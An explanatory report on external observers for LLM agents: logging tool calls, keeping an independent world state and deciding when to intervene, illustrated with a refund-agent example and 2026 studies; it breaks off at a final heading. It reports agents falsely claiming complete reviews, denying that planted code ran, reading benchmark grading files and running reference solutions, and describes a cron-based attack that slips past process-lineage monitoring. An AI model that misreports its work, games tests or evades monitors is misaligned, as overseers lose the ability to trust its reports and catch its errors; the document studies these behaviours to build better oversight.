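# External observers for LLM agents: recording what an agent does, keeping a separate account of the world, and deciding when to intervene

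## What an external observer is and what it is made of

An external observer is a software component that watches an AI agent from outside. It records what the agent does, keeps its own account of the things the agent works on (orders, files, bookings), and intervenes under conditions its designers set in advance. The agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Such agents write software and search for information, and some can spend money or delete files.

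An observer is useful because an agent's closing message is text from a model, and a false "done" reads like a true one. Anyone who relies on the message needs a second source to check it.

The component has no settled name. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay that treats agents as a programming-languages problem, uses the term "runtime monitor". *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) calls the corresponding part an "execution harness", and *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) uses "observer". The three designs differ a good deal, most of all in how much power they give the component over the agent.

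### The agent loop

An LLM on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model text containing the task, a description of the available tools, and everything that has happened so far. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as "look up this order". The harness carries out the request against the real database or payment service, appends the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. The text the model can read at one time is its context window, and the ordered record of the whole run is the trajectory.

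*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) puts this into notation. After t steps the trajectory is τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that the environment returned. The agent then draws its next action from its policy π, given the task x and the trajectory:

aₜ₊₁ ∼ π( · | x, τₜ)

*When to Intervene?* (2026) uses nearly the same formula but adds the agent's recorded reasoning to the trajectory. The policy is conditioned on very little, and information about the database or the bank account reaches it only through earlier observations in τ. The same policy generates the closing message, under the same conditions as every earlier action.

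Take an invented case, a refund agent at an online shop. A customer asks for a $245 refund and a confirmation email. Then:

1. The agent reads the order.
2. The agent calls the refund tool, and the call times out.
3. The agent sends the email.
4. The agent reports that it has processed the refund.

A timeout means only that no answer came back in time. The payment service may have moved the money before the connection dropped, or the request may never have arrived.

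### One context for the plan, the memory and the report

An LLM agent usually keeps its plan, its memory of what has happened, and the material for its final report in a single context window. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists the current context window as the agent's working memory, and includes "evaluation and monitoring", the comparison of actual with predicted outcomes, as another component of the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around such models, describes a coding agent with no outside support, in which the model has to keep the repository's structure, the project's conventions, the state of the workflow and its interactions with tools active in one fragile prompt.

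A single mistake can spread to an agent's plan, notes and report. Suppose the agent records that it has saved a file, although the save call returned nothing. The plan moves on to deleting the original, the notes list the save as completed, and the report repeats the claim. A person who compares the three will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation, even though they all rely on the same mistaken record.

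*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a production personal-assistant system with roughly 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a logging bug stored an HTTP 400 error page (a web server's standard reply to a malformed request) in a cache. A downstream model received the error strings instead of news, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. Wu attributes the fault to the system that polluted the model's context, because the model behaved exactly as expected from its training by producing fluent text from that context.

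The incidents come from one system with one human operator, who sorted them with an AI assistant and without independent annotators. The frequencies probably do not carry over to other systems, but the mechanism might well do so, since it requires only a bad entry in the context and a model that writes well.

A separate memory store does not solve the problem if the agent writes to it. As Barke and Murali note, an agent may revise its own memory, plans and instructions during a run, and a false entry in the store then remains after the context window that produced it is gone.

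### The four parts

The first part of an observer is a log of behavioural facts. A behavioural fact is a record, written by software other than the agent, of what the agent did or what a tool returned, such as "the agent called the delete tool on this file; the tool returned 'permission denied'". If the agent then says it has deleted the file, the log can record as a fact that the agent made this claim, but not that the file was deleted.

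Tool calls are the obvious thing to log because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through them (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026). The tool interface is therefore a single point where an observer can record everything the agent does to the outside world, provided the agent has no other way to affect it.

An observer can detect only what shows up in the data its designers choose to log. Barke and Murali describe a log that covers only the reading and sending of emails. If an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply, no rule over that log can catch the leak. Wu found the same limit in an observer that reads the finished texts the system pushes to its user. When Wu reviewed 24 labelled incidents, 16 had left no trace in any of those texts, including incidents such as a skipped deployment step or a gateway process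 that died silently.

The second part is the world state, a structured account of the things the task concerns, with the evidence for each entry. The observer builds this account from the log, rather than working from the log directly, because many failures are invisible in any single event. Gu and Zhu consider an agent that deploys software releases, each of which requires a human approval. If the agent uses one approval twice, both calls are well-formed and point to a genuine approval. Only a running count of approvals granted and used shows that the second deployment has none. In Barke and Murali's version, the state holds the facts established so far, the source of each fact, the constraints still in force, and any unmet obligations.

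The world state must also allow an entry to be marked "unknown". *ETA* (2026), a design for robots and simulated bodies, separates the agent that proposes commands, the interface that checks and dispatches them, and the world that carries them out. When the interface cannot tell whether a command went through, it requires a new observation instead of guessing, and the system may not take another step that depends on the state of the world until it has one. If the observations keep failing, the system stops.

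The third part is the triggers, which are conditions for starting an intervention, based on the log, the world state or the agent's claims. The fourth part is the intervention itself, such as a warning to the agent, a blocked call, a rollback or a handover to a person.

Barke and Murali combine all of this in their own refund example, separate from the $245 case above. Their agent fetches order 4821 and checks the return policy. From those two steps, the monitor records in its state that the user has logged in, that the order exists, and that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The state also holds an open obligation to verify receipt of the return before issuing a refund. The agent now tries to refund $127. The call is well formed and its arguments are valid, but the refund requires the status "received" and the state holds "not_shipped", so the monitor blocks the call. The agent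 then replans and asks for confirmation of the return. The example comes from an essay and has no running system or measurements behind it, but it is one of the most compact illustrations of the four parts in the literature.

Designs differ in how much power they give the last part. In Gu and Zhu's design, every tool call must pass the harness before it reaches the world. Wu's observer can only report, and a human decides what to do. Wu adopted this rule after an earlier auditing component that applied its own fixes caused three incidents.

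### Self-reflection, prompt instructions and later evaluation

Three other practices serve similar ends and are easy to confuse with an observer.

In self-reflection the same model rereads its own work and looks for mistakes. This can help, especially when a tool has returned a plain error message that the agent passed over. But the model rereads the same context. If the false line is already there, the second reading starts from it, and no new evidence comes in unless the agent decides to go and fetch some. (How often agents misreport their own work, and how often they catch it, is an empirical matter with its own literature.)

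An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never deploy without approval", is easy to add and often works. Gu and Zhu object that the rule is "only a request to the LLM". It shares a context window with everything else the model reads, including any text an attacker has inserted, and the model might not follow it. The instruction also doesn't keep count of approvals. An observer that enforces the same rule stores the number of unused approvals in its own memory and refuses the call when that number is zero, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

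Evaluation after deployment examines finished runs to improve the next version of the agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, retells a case from the AI company Anthropic. Users complained that its research agent missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system. The traces let them repair the agent, but this came too late for users who had already received a poor answer. An external observer is meant to help while the run is still in progress.

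That boundary is less strict than it sounds. Wu's observer runs once a day on texts that have already gone out, so it catches a bad digest within 24 hours, but only after the user could have read it.

Observers also vary in how external they are. Many include a model judge, which is an LLM that assesses another model's output and can share that model's weaknesses. Wu cites research in which LLM evaluators recognised and favoured their own outputs. Wu also describes an observer whose software showed its judge only the beginning and end of long documents to save space. The judge then reported that the observed system had truncated a document, at exactly the point where the observer had cut it. Wu's remedy was to tell the judge about the sampling and require word-for-word quotations as evidence. Ordinary code now discards any quotation that it cannot find in the document. An observer's independence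 therefore depends on getting evidence by a route that the agent's text cannot alter. A second model that reads only the agent's summary is nominally external but has no independent evidence.

### Ancestry

Most of this is older than LLMs. Runtime verification, a branch of software engineering, checks whether a single run of a program satisfies a stated property. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They argue that it needs at least three verdicts, true, false and inconclusive, because a run that has broken no rule so far may still break one at the next step. They also describe an architecture with layers for logging, monitoring, diagnosis and mitigation. These are close to the observer's four parts, although the diagnosis layer identifies the faulty component and does not keep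 an account of the world. Supervisory control comes from engineering. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys a theory of systems that change through abrupt events. A supervisor in that theory can forbid some events but not others, and cannot make any event happen. Gu and Zhu apply this to agents, where the harness can refuse a tool call but cannot control what a tool returns or what a human decides. A third source is "gray failure", from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), whose *Gray Failure* studies incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A system is in gray failure when at least one application that uses it finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. In one case, virtual machines had lost their network connections, but their "I am alive" signals travelled by a local path that still worked, so the monitor reported no fault until users complained.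 Wu calls the LLM counterpart "fail-plausible", meaning that the error comes out as convincing text, which may deceive the user as well as the monitor. People still caught about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's system by reading the output as a user would and noticing that something looked off, but in the refund example nothing about the customer's confirmation email looks off.

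## Deciding whether the agent can check its own work

The refund agent could look up the payment itself before it writes to the customer. If agents made such checks reliably, an outside observer would add expense and little benefit. So the first decision is whether to build one. That depends on how often agents catch their own mistakes and how accurately they report what they did, both of which researchers have measured.

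### How much agents catch

A terminal agent works by typing commands into a command line, so it can easily test its own work by running the program it has just written. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much ten such agents gain from testing their own work. Each agent attempted the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times. All ten used the same simple scaffold, whose prompt contains no instruction to verify anything.

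An agent's check can pass because the work is right or because the check is weak, so the researchers needed a separate test of whether the work was correct when the agent checked it. Without seeing the official grade, three model judges read each run and located the earliest point where the agent had a complete solution. They also classified whether the agent's next checks found an error, found no error, or gave no usable result. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own grader on the result.

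In one run where self-checking worked well, the model GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent ran the compiler, which rejected line 13. The agent then changed that step, compiled again and stopped with a correct proof.

Agents attempted some check in 99.53% of cases. When a check showed an error, the error was real 92.65% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. In a few of the remaining cases, the check crashed or timed out. The agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors that their checks exposed.

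A passing check is therefore weak evidence. On average about 32% of first solutions were correct, and the agents' checks passed about 90% of the correct ones and up to 39% of the wrong ones. Putting these averages into Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | passed) ≈ (0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52

which is close to the 51.52% that Luo and colleagues measured. A pass took a solution from about a one-in-three chance of being right to about one in two.

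The detection figure may overstate how well the agents caught their errors, because the judges counted an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice. However, these results cover only the first complete solution and the first round of checks. The agents kept working afterwards, and average accuracy rose from 31.93% at that first solution to 57.34% at the end of the run. An operator who dropped self-checking because an observer was in place would probably lose a lot of accuracy.

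Better models don't obviously solve the problem of detecting errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exposed only 49.60% of its wrong solutions with its own checks, though it repaired 75.46% of the errors it exposed. The much weaker Qwen3.5-9B exposed 69.75% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 23.65% of those. I suspect a strong model's remaining errors are the subtle ones, which its own tests are least likely to catch.

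Training can help an agent check its own work. Luo and colleagues let three Qwen models produce a complete attempt, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and then trained the original models on those continuations. Success rates rose by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. For anyone able to retrain their agent, this is an alternative to building an observer, although the best of the three models still failed more than a third of its attempts.

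### Reports of work that never happened

A compiler rejects a bad proof, but no similar check catches an agent that falsely writes "I reviewed all the files". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check such statements mechanically, without guessing at the agent's intent.

They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files or vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each set of files fit in the context windows of all eight proprietary models, so those models could have read everything.

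Before scoring, software listed every line of text that occurs in only one file of the collection. If such a line appeared in the output of a tool call, the file counted as "touched". A file name in a directory listing did not count. The test was still very lenient, because an agent could pass it on a long file after seeing one line in a search result.

A model judge then received the agent's final message and written review, along with a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. With this list, the judge did not have to work out what the agent had done and could simply decide whether the agent had admitted skipping files, left this unmentioned, or claimed to have read everything.

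In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The table gives Smyth and colleagues' counts by model. Its last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
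|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
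| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |

How well a check works depends on which of the two kinds of misleading report the agent makes. When Claude Opus 5 didn't admit the gap, it always made an explicit false claim, so a check for such claims would catch all of its misleading reports, but only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62.

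The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers at least knew the review was partial.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it helps to make agents split the work among subagents, which are further agents that the first one starts and directs. In 1,200 extra runs with six models, they either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. That seems right, but a user might care more about the total number of misleading reports, which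 by these figures fell from about 276 to about 183 because more reviews were complete.

These rates should not be used directly to plan for another agent, because they come from only five scenarios. The researchers designed those scenarios to stress thorough reading after simpler collections had failed to elicit the behaviour reliably.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. OpenAI had already tried to train this behaviour out. After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible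 tasks in training and rewarded it for honestly admitting failure. Even so, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were misleading.

In all these cases, the agent's own tool records already contained the evidence against the claim. Catching the discrepancy required a program that counts and something able to read the agent's report.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

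Sometimes the transcript doesn't show whether the agent's work succeeded. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small experiment with such a case. An agent repeatedly edits a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator computes the number of sign-ups from four properties of the page: whether it has a clear call to action, how heavy it is, how many steps the sign-up takes and how long the text is. The simulator runs on a network that the agent cannot reach.

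The agent stayed the same throughout. What varied was the gate that decided whether to keep each change:

- The self-verdict kept a change if the agent had edited files and given a reason for the edit.
- A separate, stronger model read the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but had no access to the simulator.
- The outside evaluator kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Each gate ran three times, for six cycles each time. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but there was none in 56% of them. In one run under the self-verdict, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104, as the agent removed needless steps and rewrote a weak landing page. It then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the loop still recorded all six cycles as improvements.

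The separate judge did only slightly better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a styled banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could have worked out the page's size from the files, but it had no way of knowing how much size mattered to these simulated users.

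Park and Choi then ran a control task where anyone could see success in the files. The task called for a page with a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unproductive changes on this task, while half of the changes accepted under the self-verdict achieved nothing.

That last number is limited evidence about whether the agent can check its own work. The self-verdict gate accepted whatever the agent had done without having it go through the five requirements, so the gate's error rate is just the rate at which the agent made useless edits. The agent might have done well if it had been given the checklist and asked to use it. The judge was also the stronger model, so the control doesn't isolate the benefit of having a second party.

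The drop from 44% to 0 is much more informative, because the visibility of success changed while the judge stayed the same. The outside evaluator's error rate was zero on both tasks, but this was guaranteed because the same simulator made its decisions and scored them. The pilot had three runs per gate, and the researchers chose the simulator's weights, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

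Outside evidence is also useful only if someone has chosen a sensible thing to measure. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator recorded more sign-ups and scored the change as an improvement. The judge objected that the change would only inflate the number of unverified accounts, which would probably have been true in a real business.

### A different judge or different evidence

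People who argue for an outside observer often have two benefits in mind at once. The observer is a different judge with no stake in the original reasoning, and it has access to evidence that the agent lacked or did not look at.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, argue mainly for a different judge. Their auditor is a small model that follows a run by a team of agents and sees only the run so far. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible.

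The case for a separate auditor starts from the idea that judging a step is easier than producing one, so a small model trained only for judging can oversee a larger one. A model that rereads its own reasoning is also at a disadvantage, because the same parameters made that reasoning seem plausible the first time. Constant reflection can also interfere with the work, since an agent may change a step that was right. With a separate auditor, an operator can retrain it or change how readily it raises an alarm without changing the agents.

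The experimental evidence for using a separate auditor is weaker than it first looks. Zhang and colleagues score auditors on how often they identify the exact step where a failed run went wrong, penalising both missed failures and misplaced alarms. Their auditor scores 66.44 out of 100, while the same base model with self-reflection prompts scores 23.38. They present this gap as evidence for an external auditor.

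But a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, had produced the runs, so the self-reflecting model was judging another model's work, just as the trained auditor was. Only the auditor had been trained for the task. Without that training, the base model scores 21.05 as a plain auditor, slightly below the self-reflection version. The comparison therefore supports training a specialist, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent should judge its own work.

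Training a specialist can still reduce false alarms. The trained auditor raised them on 2.4% of sound runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, raised them on 43.2%, a rate few operators would accept.

The main objection to using a different judge is that a second model with the same information may make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent and a second checker each miss 39% of the agent's wrong solutions. If their misses are independent, about 15% of the wrong solutions get past both (0.39 × 0.39). If they miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing and 39% still get through. The second checker's value therefore depends on how often it misses errors that the agent has also missed, and a good average score on someone else's runs doesn't establish that.

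Separate parameters don't guarantee independence either. Zhang and colleagues say that their auditor's parameters and supervision are independent of the agents it watches, but they used GPT-5.4 to help screen the successful runs of its smaller relative, GPT-5.4-mini, before training the auditor on them. If both models tend to miss the same kind of mistake, the auditor may learn to miss it too.

Even an independent reader cannot resolve some failures from the transcript alone. A second model reading the refund agent's run would see a timeout followed by a confident report. It should object that nothing supports the report, but it could not tell whether the customer had been paid. A single query to the payment service could settle that, even if the refund agent made it.

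In the Coq example, the agent consulted a compiler, with no second judge. For many tasks, the simplest fix may be to require such a query before the agent can report success. The agent could still pick the wrong query or misread the answer. The terminal agents' checks missed 38.57% of wrong solutions, which suggests that this risk is large. Ordinary software that runs a fixed query and compares the result removes much of it.

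Model judges can still be useful. Park and Choi cite work by Gabor and colleagues in which a judge reading coding runs detected cheating very well, and hidden tests added little. They also cite Advani's study of false success, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts detected the failures reliably. A judge needs to be given the relevant evidence, and even then it may not use it.

### Measuring the problem first

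None of the published rates applies directly to a particular refund agent, or to anyone else's system. But an operator can estimate the local rate from runs that have already finished, without building an observer:

1. Choose one kind of task and write down what the system of record must show for "done" to be true. For the refund agent, this might be a payment of the right amount, for the right order, that the payment service accepted before the agent sent its email.
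2. Draw finished runs at random. A sample of complaints won't do, because it leaves out every failure that nobody noticed.
3. Write down what the agent claimed in each run before looking at the records. Keep admissions of failure separate from claims of success, as Smyth and colleagues did.
4. Query the system of record, using its history to recover the state at the time of the report. (A colleague may have fixed the refund the next day.) Mark each claim as true, false or impossible to settle.
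5. Divide the false claims of completion by all the claims of completion that the records could settle. Report the unsettled ones alongside.

A model can help with the third step, but a person should check a good part of its work. Luo and colleagues compared their three judges with human-corrected labels on 20 runs and found joint accuracy between 76.67% and 86.67%. For tasks without a permanent record, such as work on files, their replay method may work instead. It involves rebuilding the environment, repeating the agent's commands and inspecting the result.

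The sample need not be huge, but a small one leaves the error rate uncertain. If the invented refund agent claimed success in 200 sampled runs and the payment records contradict 10 of those claims, the estimated rate of false claims is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9.0%. If the records contradict none of 100 claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. At 5%, an agent that reports 1,000 refunds a month sends about 50 customers a false confirmation.

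Park and Choi think a separate evaluator isn't worth adding for short or one-off work, or where anyone can check completion from the transcript. Some caution is warranted, because the terminal agents' tasks were also checkable and the agents' own checks still missed many errors. A low measured rate of missed errors is a better reason to do without an evaluator than a general belief that the task is easy to check.

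If the rate is too high, the operator should note where the evidence against each false claim was. For some claims, such as one about a file the agent never opened, the evidence will be in the agent's own log, where a simple program could find it. For others, it will be only in the payment records, so the observer will need its own access to those. The claims marked "impossible to settle" deserve the most attention, because an observer could not settle them either until someone creates the missing record.

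## Recording what the agent did

Settling a claim about a refund requires a record of what happened when the agent requested the refund. Software other than the agent has to write that record, because agents leave most of their actions out of their own reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Much of this omission is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

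Agents' final reports also sometimes contradict what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) put agents in workspaces containing a file with the same name as a software library, so that a program could load the planted file by mistake. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents mentioned the security issue in only 13 of the final reports, and in three of those they denied that the code had run. Independent audits counted 2, 6 and 19 executions in those three trials.

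Developers can capture the facts inside the agent's own software, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system.

### Inside the agent framework

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, present a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper. When the agent's software calls the method, the wrapper does the following:

1. It writes a "start" record with the method's name, a summary of its arguments and the time.
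2. It runs the original method.
3. It writes a "complete" record with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method raised an exception, Python's signal that something went wrong, it writes an "error" record instead.
4. It passes the result or the exception back, so the agent behaves as before.

The package also records prompts, model replies, and calls to web services and databases. The wrapper runs inside the loop, so these events are easy to tie to agent steps. Each record has one identifier for the run and another for the operation.

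The wrapper misses anything that happens outside the methods it wraps. If the agent runs a shell script, the log contains one record for the command and none for the files the script opened. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent-Warden* that this kind of log may omit the activity of generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes.

AgentTrace's three statuses are also a poor fit for the refund agent. If the refund tool raises an exception when the call times out, the wrapper writes "error". If the tool catches the timeout and returns the text "timed out", the wrapper writes "complete". A reader can't tell from either status that the payment is in doubt. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the package so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That makes sense for debugging, but it means a refund could go through without leaving a record.

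### At the gateway

A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call, forwards it to the tool and returns the reply. It can keep the exact request and reply, which for a refund include the order number, the amount and the payment service's response. *Auditable Agents* (2026) examines a gateway called Aegis, which works with 14 agent frameworks. For each call, Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and whether it allowed or blocked the call.

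The gateway misses actions that take another route, such as a command the agent runs directly on its own machine. It also can't capture what a tool does internally. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCPShield* (2026) explains that MCP by default returns only the tool's visible result, and the steps behind it stay on the tool's server. If a refund tool contacted the payment service three times and reported only the last attempt, the gateway would log one call.

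Matching a call to an agent step takes extra work. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that records captured at such boundaries usually contain less context about the agent than records from inside the framework. Only a few of the systems they reviewed combine the two. For an agent that makes one call at a time, a simple fix is to have the harness attach the run and step numbers to every call.

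### In the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) when chosen events occur. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. eBPF can record these calls whatever framework the agent uses. AgentSight also attaches probes to the libraries that encrypt web traffic, so it can copy the agent's prompts and the model's replies in readable form.

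*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a trajectory can leave out. One agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography, and a single action in its trajectory made 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to look up seven titles. In a malicious variant of the task, the trajectory contains one script that finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private login key and then connected to an outside host.

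Bühler and colleagues also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. In six, the agent had read the benchmark's grading files, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

A system call carries no step number, so AgentSight has to infer the connection from three clues:

- The process that made the call descends from the agent's process.
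- The call came shortly after a model reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, web address or command from the reply reappears in the call.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats this method. An attacker gets the agent to write a script and schedule it with cron, the standard Linux program for timed jobs. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. Cron is not a descendant process of the agent, and an hour is far outside the window. A matching filename might suggest a link but can't prove it.

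Bao and colleagues instead attach a label to the process that received the model's reply. The kernel probes copy the label to every file the process writes and to any process that later opens one of those files. In their test, they used the label to trace the attacker's connection back to the original request. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated events or fail to reach related ones. Cui and colleagues similarly mark processes and files but do not try to identify which instruction led to an action.

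Another practical limit is that AgentSight needs administrator-level privileges, according to its documentation. Some agents, including Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their own program file, so AgentSight also has to find that file before it can read their traffic.

For the refund agent, an operating-system log would add little to a gateway log, because the payment happens on someone else's computer. The operating-system log is much more useful for a coding agent with a shell, since a single command can set off hundreds of actions that don't pass through a gateway.

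### Measured overhead

*SchemaCaps* (2026) reports another gateway measurement, taken on a small proxy that checks each call against rules and logs its decision. The table lists it with the systems above.

| System | Capture point | Measured overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace (AlSayyad and colleagues) | Framework | None reported | None |
| Aegis (*Auditable Agents*) | Gateway | Median 8.3 ms per call; 1% of calls above 23.1 ms | 1,000 calls |
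| Proxy (*SchemaCaps*) | Gateway | 0.47 ms per call | 5 runs of 500 iterations |
| AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Operating system | 0.4% to 4.9% of running time | 3 tasks, 3 runs each |
| AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | Operating system | 1.7% to 4.5% | 3 tasks, 5 runs each |
| AgentLoupe (Bao and colleagues) | Operating system | 4.5% to 8.0% | 3 tasks, 5 runs each |
| Agent-Warden (Cui and colleagues) | Operating system | 0.2% to 3.5% | Workloads on two types of processor |
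| AgentSpy (Bühler and colleagues) | Operating system | No significant difference | 12 comparisons, 10 runs per condition |

The gateway figures are times per call, so they need converting before they can be compared with the percentages. *Auditable Agents* estimates that a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, and 8.3 ms is at most 0.8% of that. AlSayyad and colleagues give no figure but call their overhead low, which is plausible for two short records per call.

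AgentSpy's test rules out a large slowdown from monitoring but not one of a few percent, because running times varied too much to detect small effects. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the monitored agent had the shorter median time, which monitoring can't have caused.

All these overheads are small enough that I would choose a capture point for what it records and pay little attention to its speed.

### The fields of a usable record

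A record should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent asked for and what came back. It needs eight fields:

- **Identifier:** a unique number, assigned in sequence so that a missing record leaves a visible gap.
- **Time:** when the event occurred, by the recorder's clock.
- **Agent and step:** which agent acted, in which run and at which step.
- **Tool:** the tool's exact name.
- **Arguments:** the values that the agent sent.
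- **Raw result or its hash:** the reply itself, or a short fingerprint computed from it. Any change to the reply would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
- **Outcome:** success, failure or unknown.
- **Preceding event:** the identifier of the event that this one followed. For a subagent's first event, this is the event that started the subagent.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) also includes a parent event in its minimum record. When several agents and tools interact, separate logs don't show what led to a claim of completion.

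One record per call is not enough, because a crash halfway through would leave no trace of the call. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software around an agent, states the requirement formally. For every executed call p in the set T_exec, the log τ must contain a permission decision e_d, a start event e_s and a terminal event e_t, in that order:

∀p ∈ T_exec, ∃ e_d, e_s, e_t ∈ τ such that e_d ≺ e_s ≺ e_t

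The terminal event records whether the call completed or failed. If the recorder crashes during a refund, the start event has no matching terminal event, so an investigator knows which call to check. The recorder should not fill this gap afterwards. *ExecWeave* (2026), a tool that records what agents and their subprocesses do, likewise does not invent an exit event when a process legitimately outlives the command that started it.

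This works only if the start event reaches permanent storage before the call goes out. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), waiting for each record to be stored slows every call, but if logging happens in the background, records can arrive out of order and a crash can destroy the last few. The book recommends setting a separate durability requirement for each class of event. For the refund agent, I would make payments wait until the record is stored and let order lookups go ahead without waiting. The wait is short. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an operating system's kernel, reports that adding a record in memory takes 0.73 microseconds and estimates about 1 millisecond for a permanent write.

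Governed MCP stores a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a saved request is the original, but can't read the refund amount from it. The refund log should therefore keep the order number and the amount in plain text. A hash also does little to protect short values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

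### The log of the refund example

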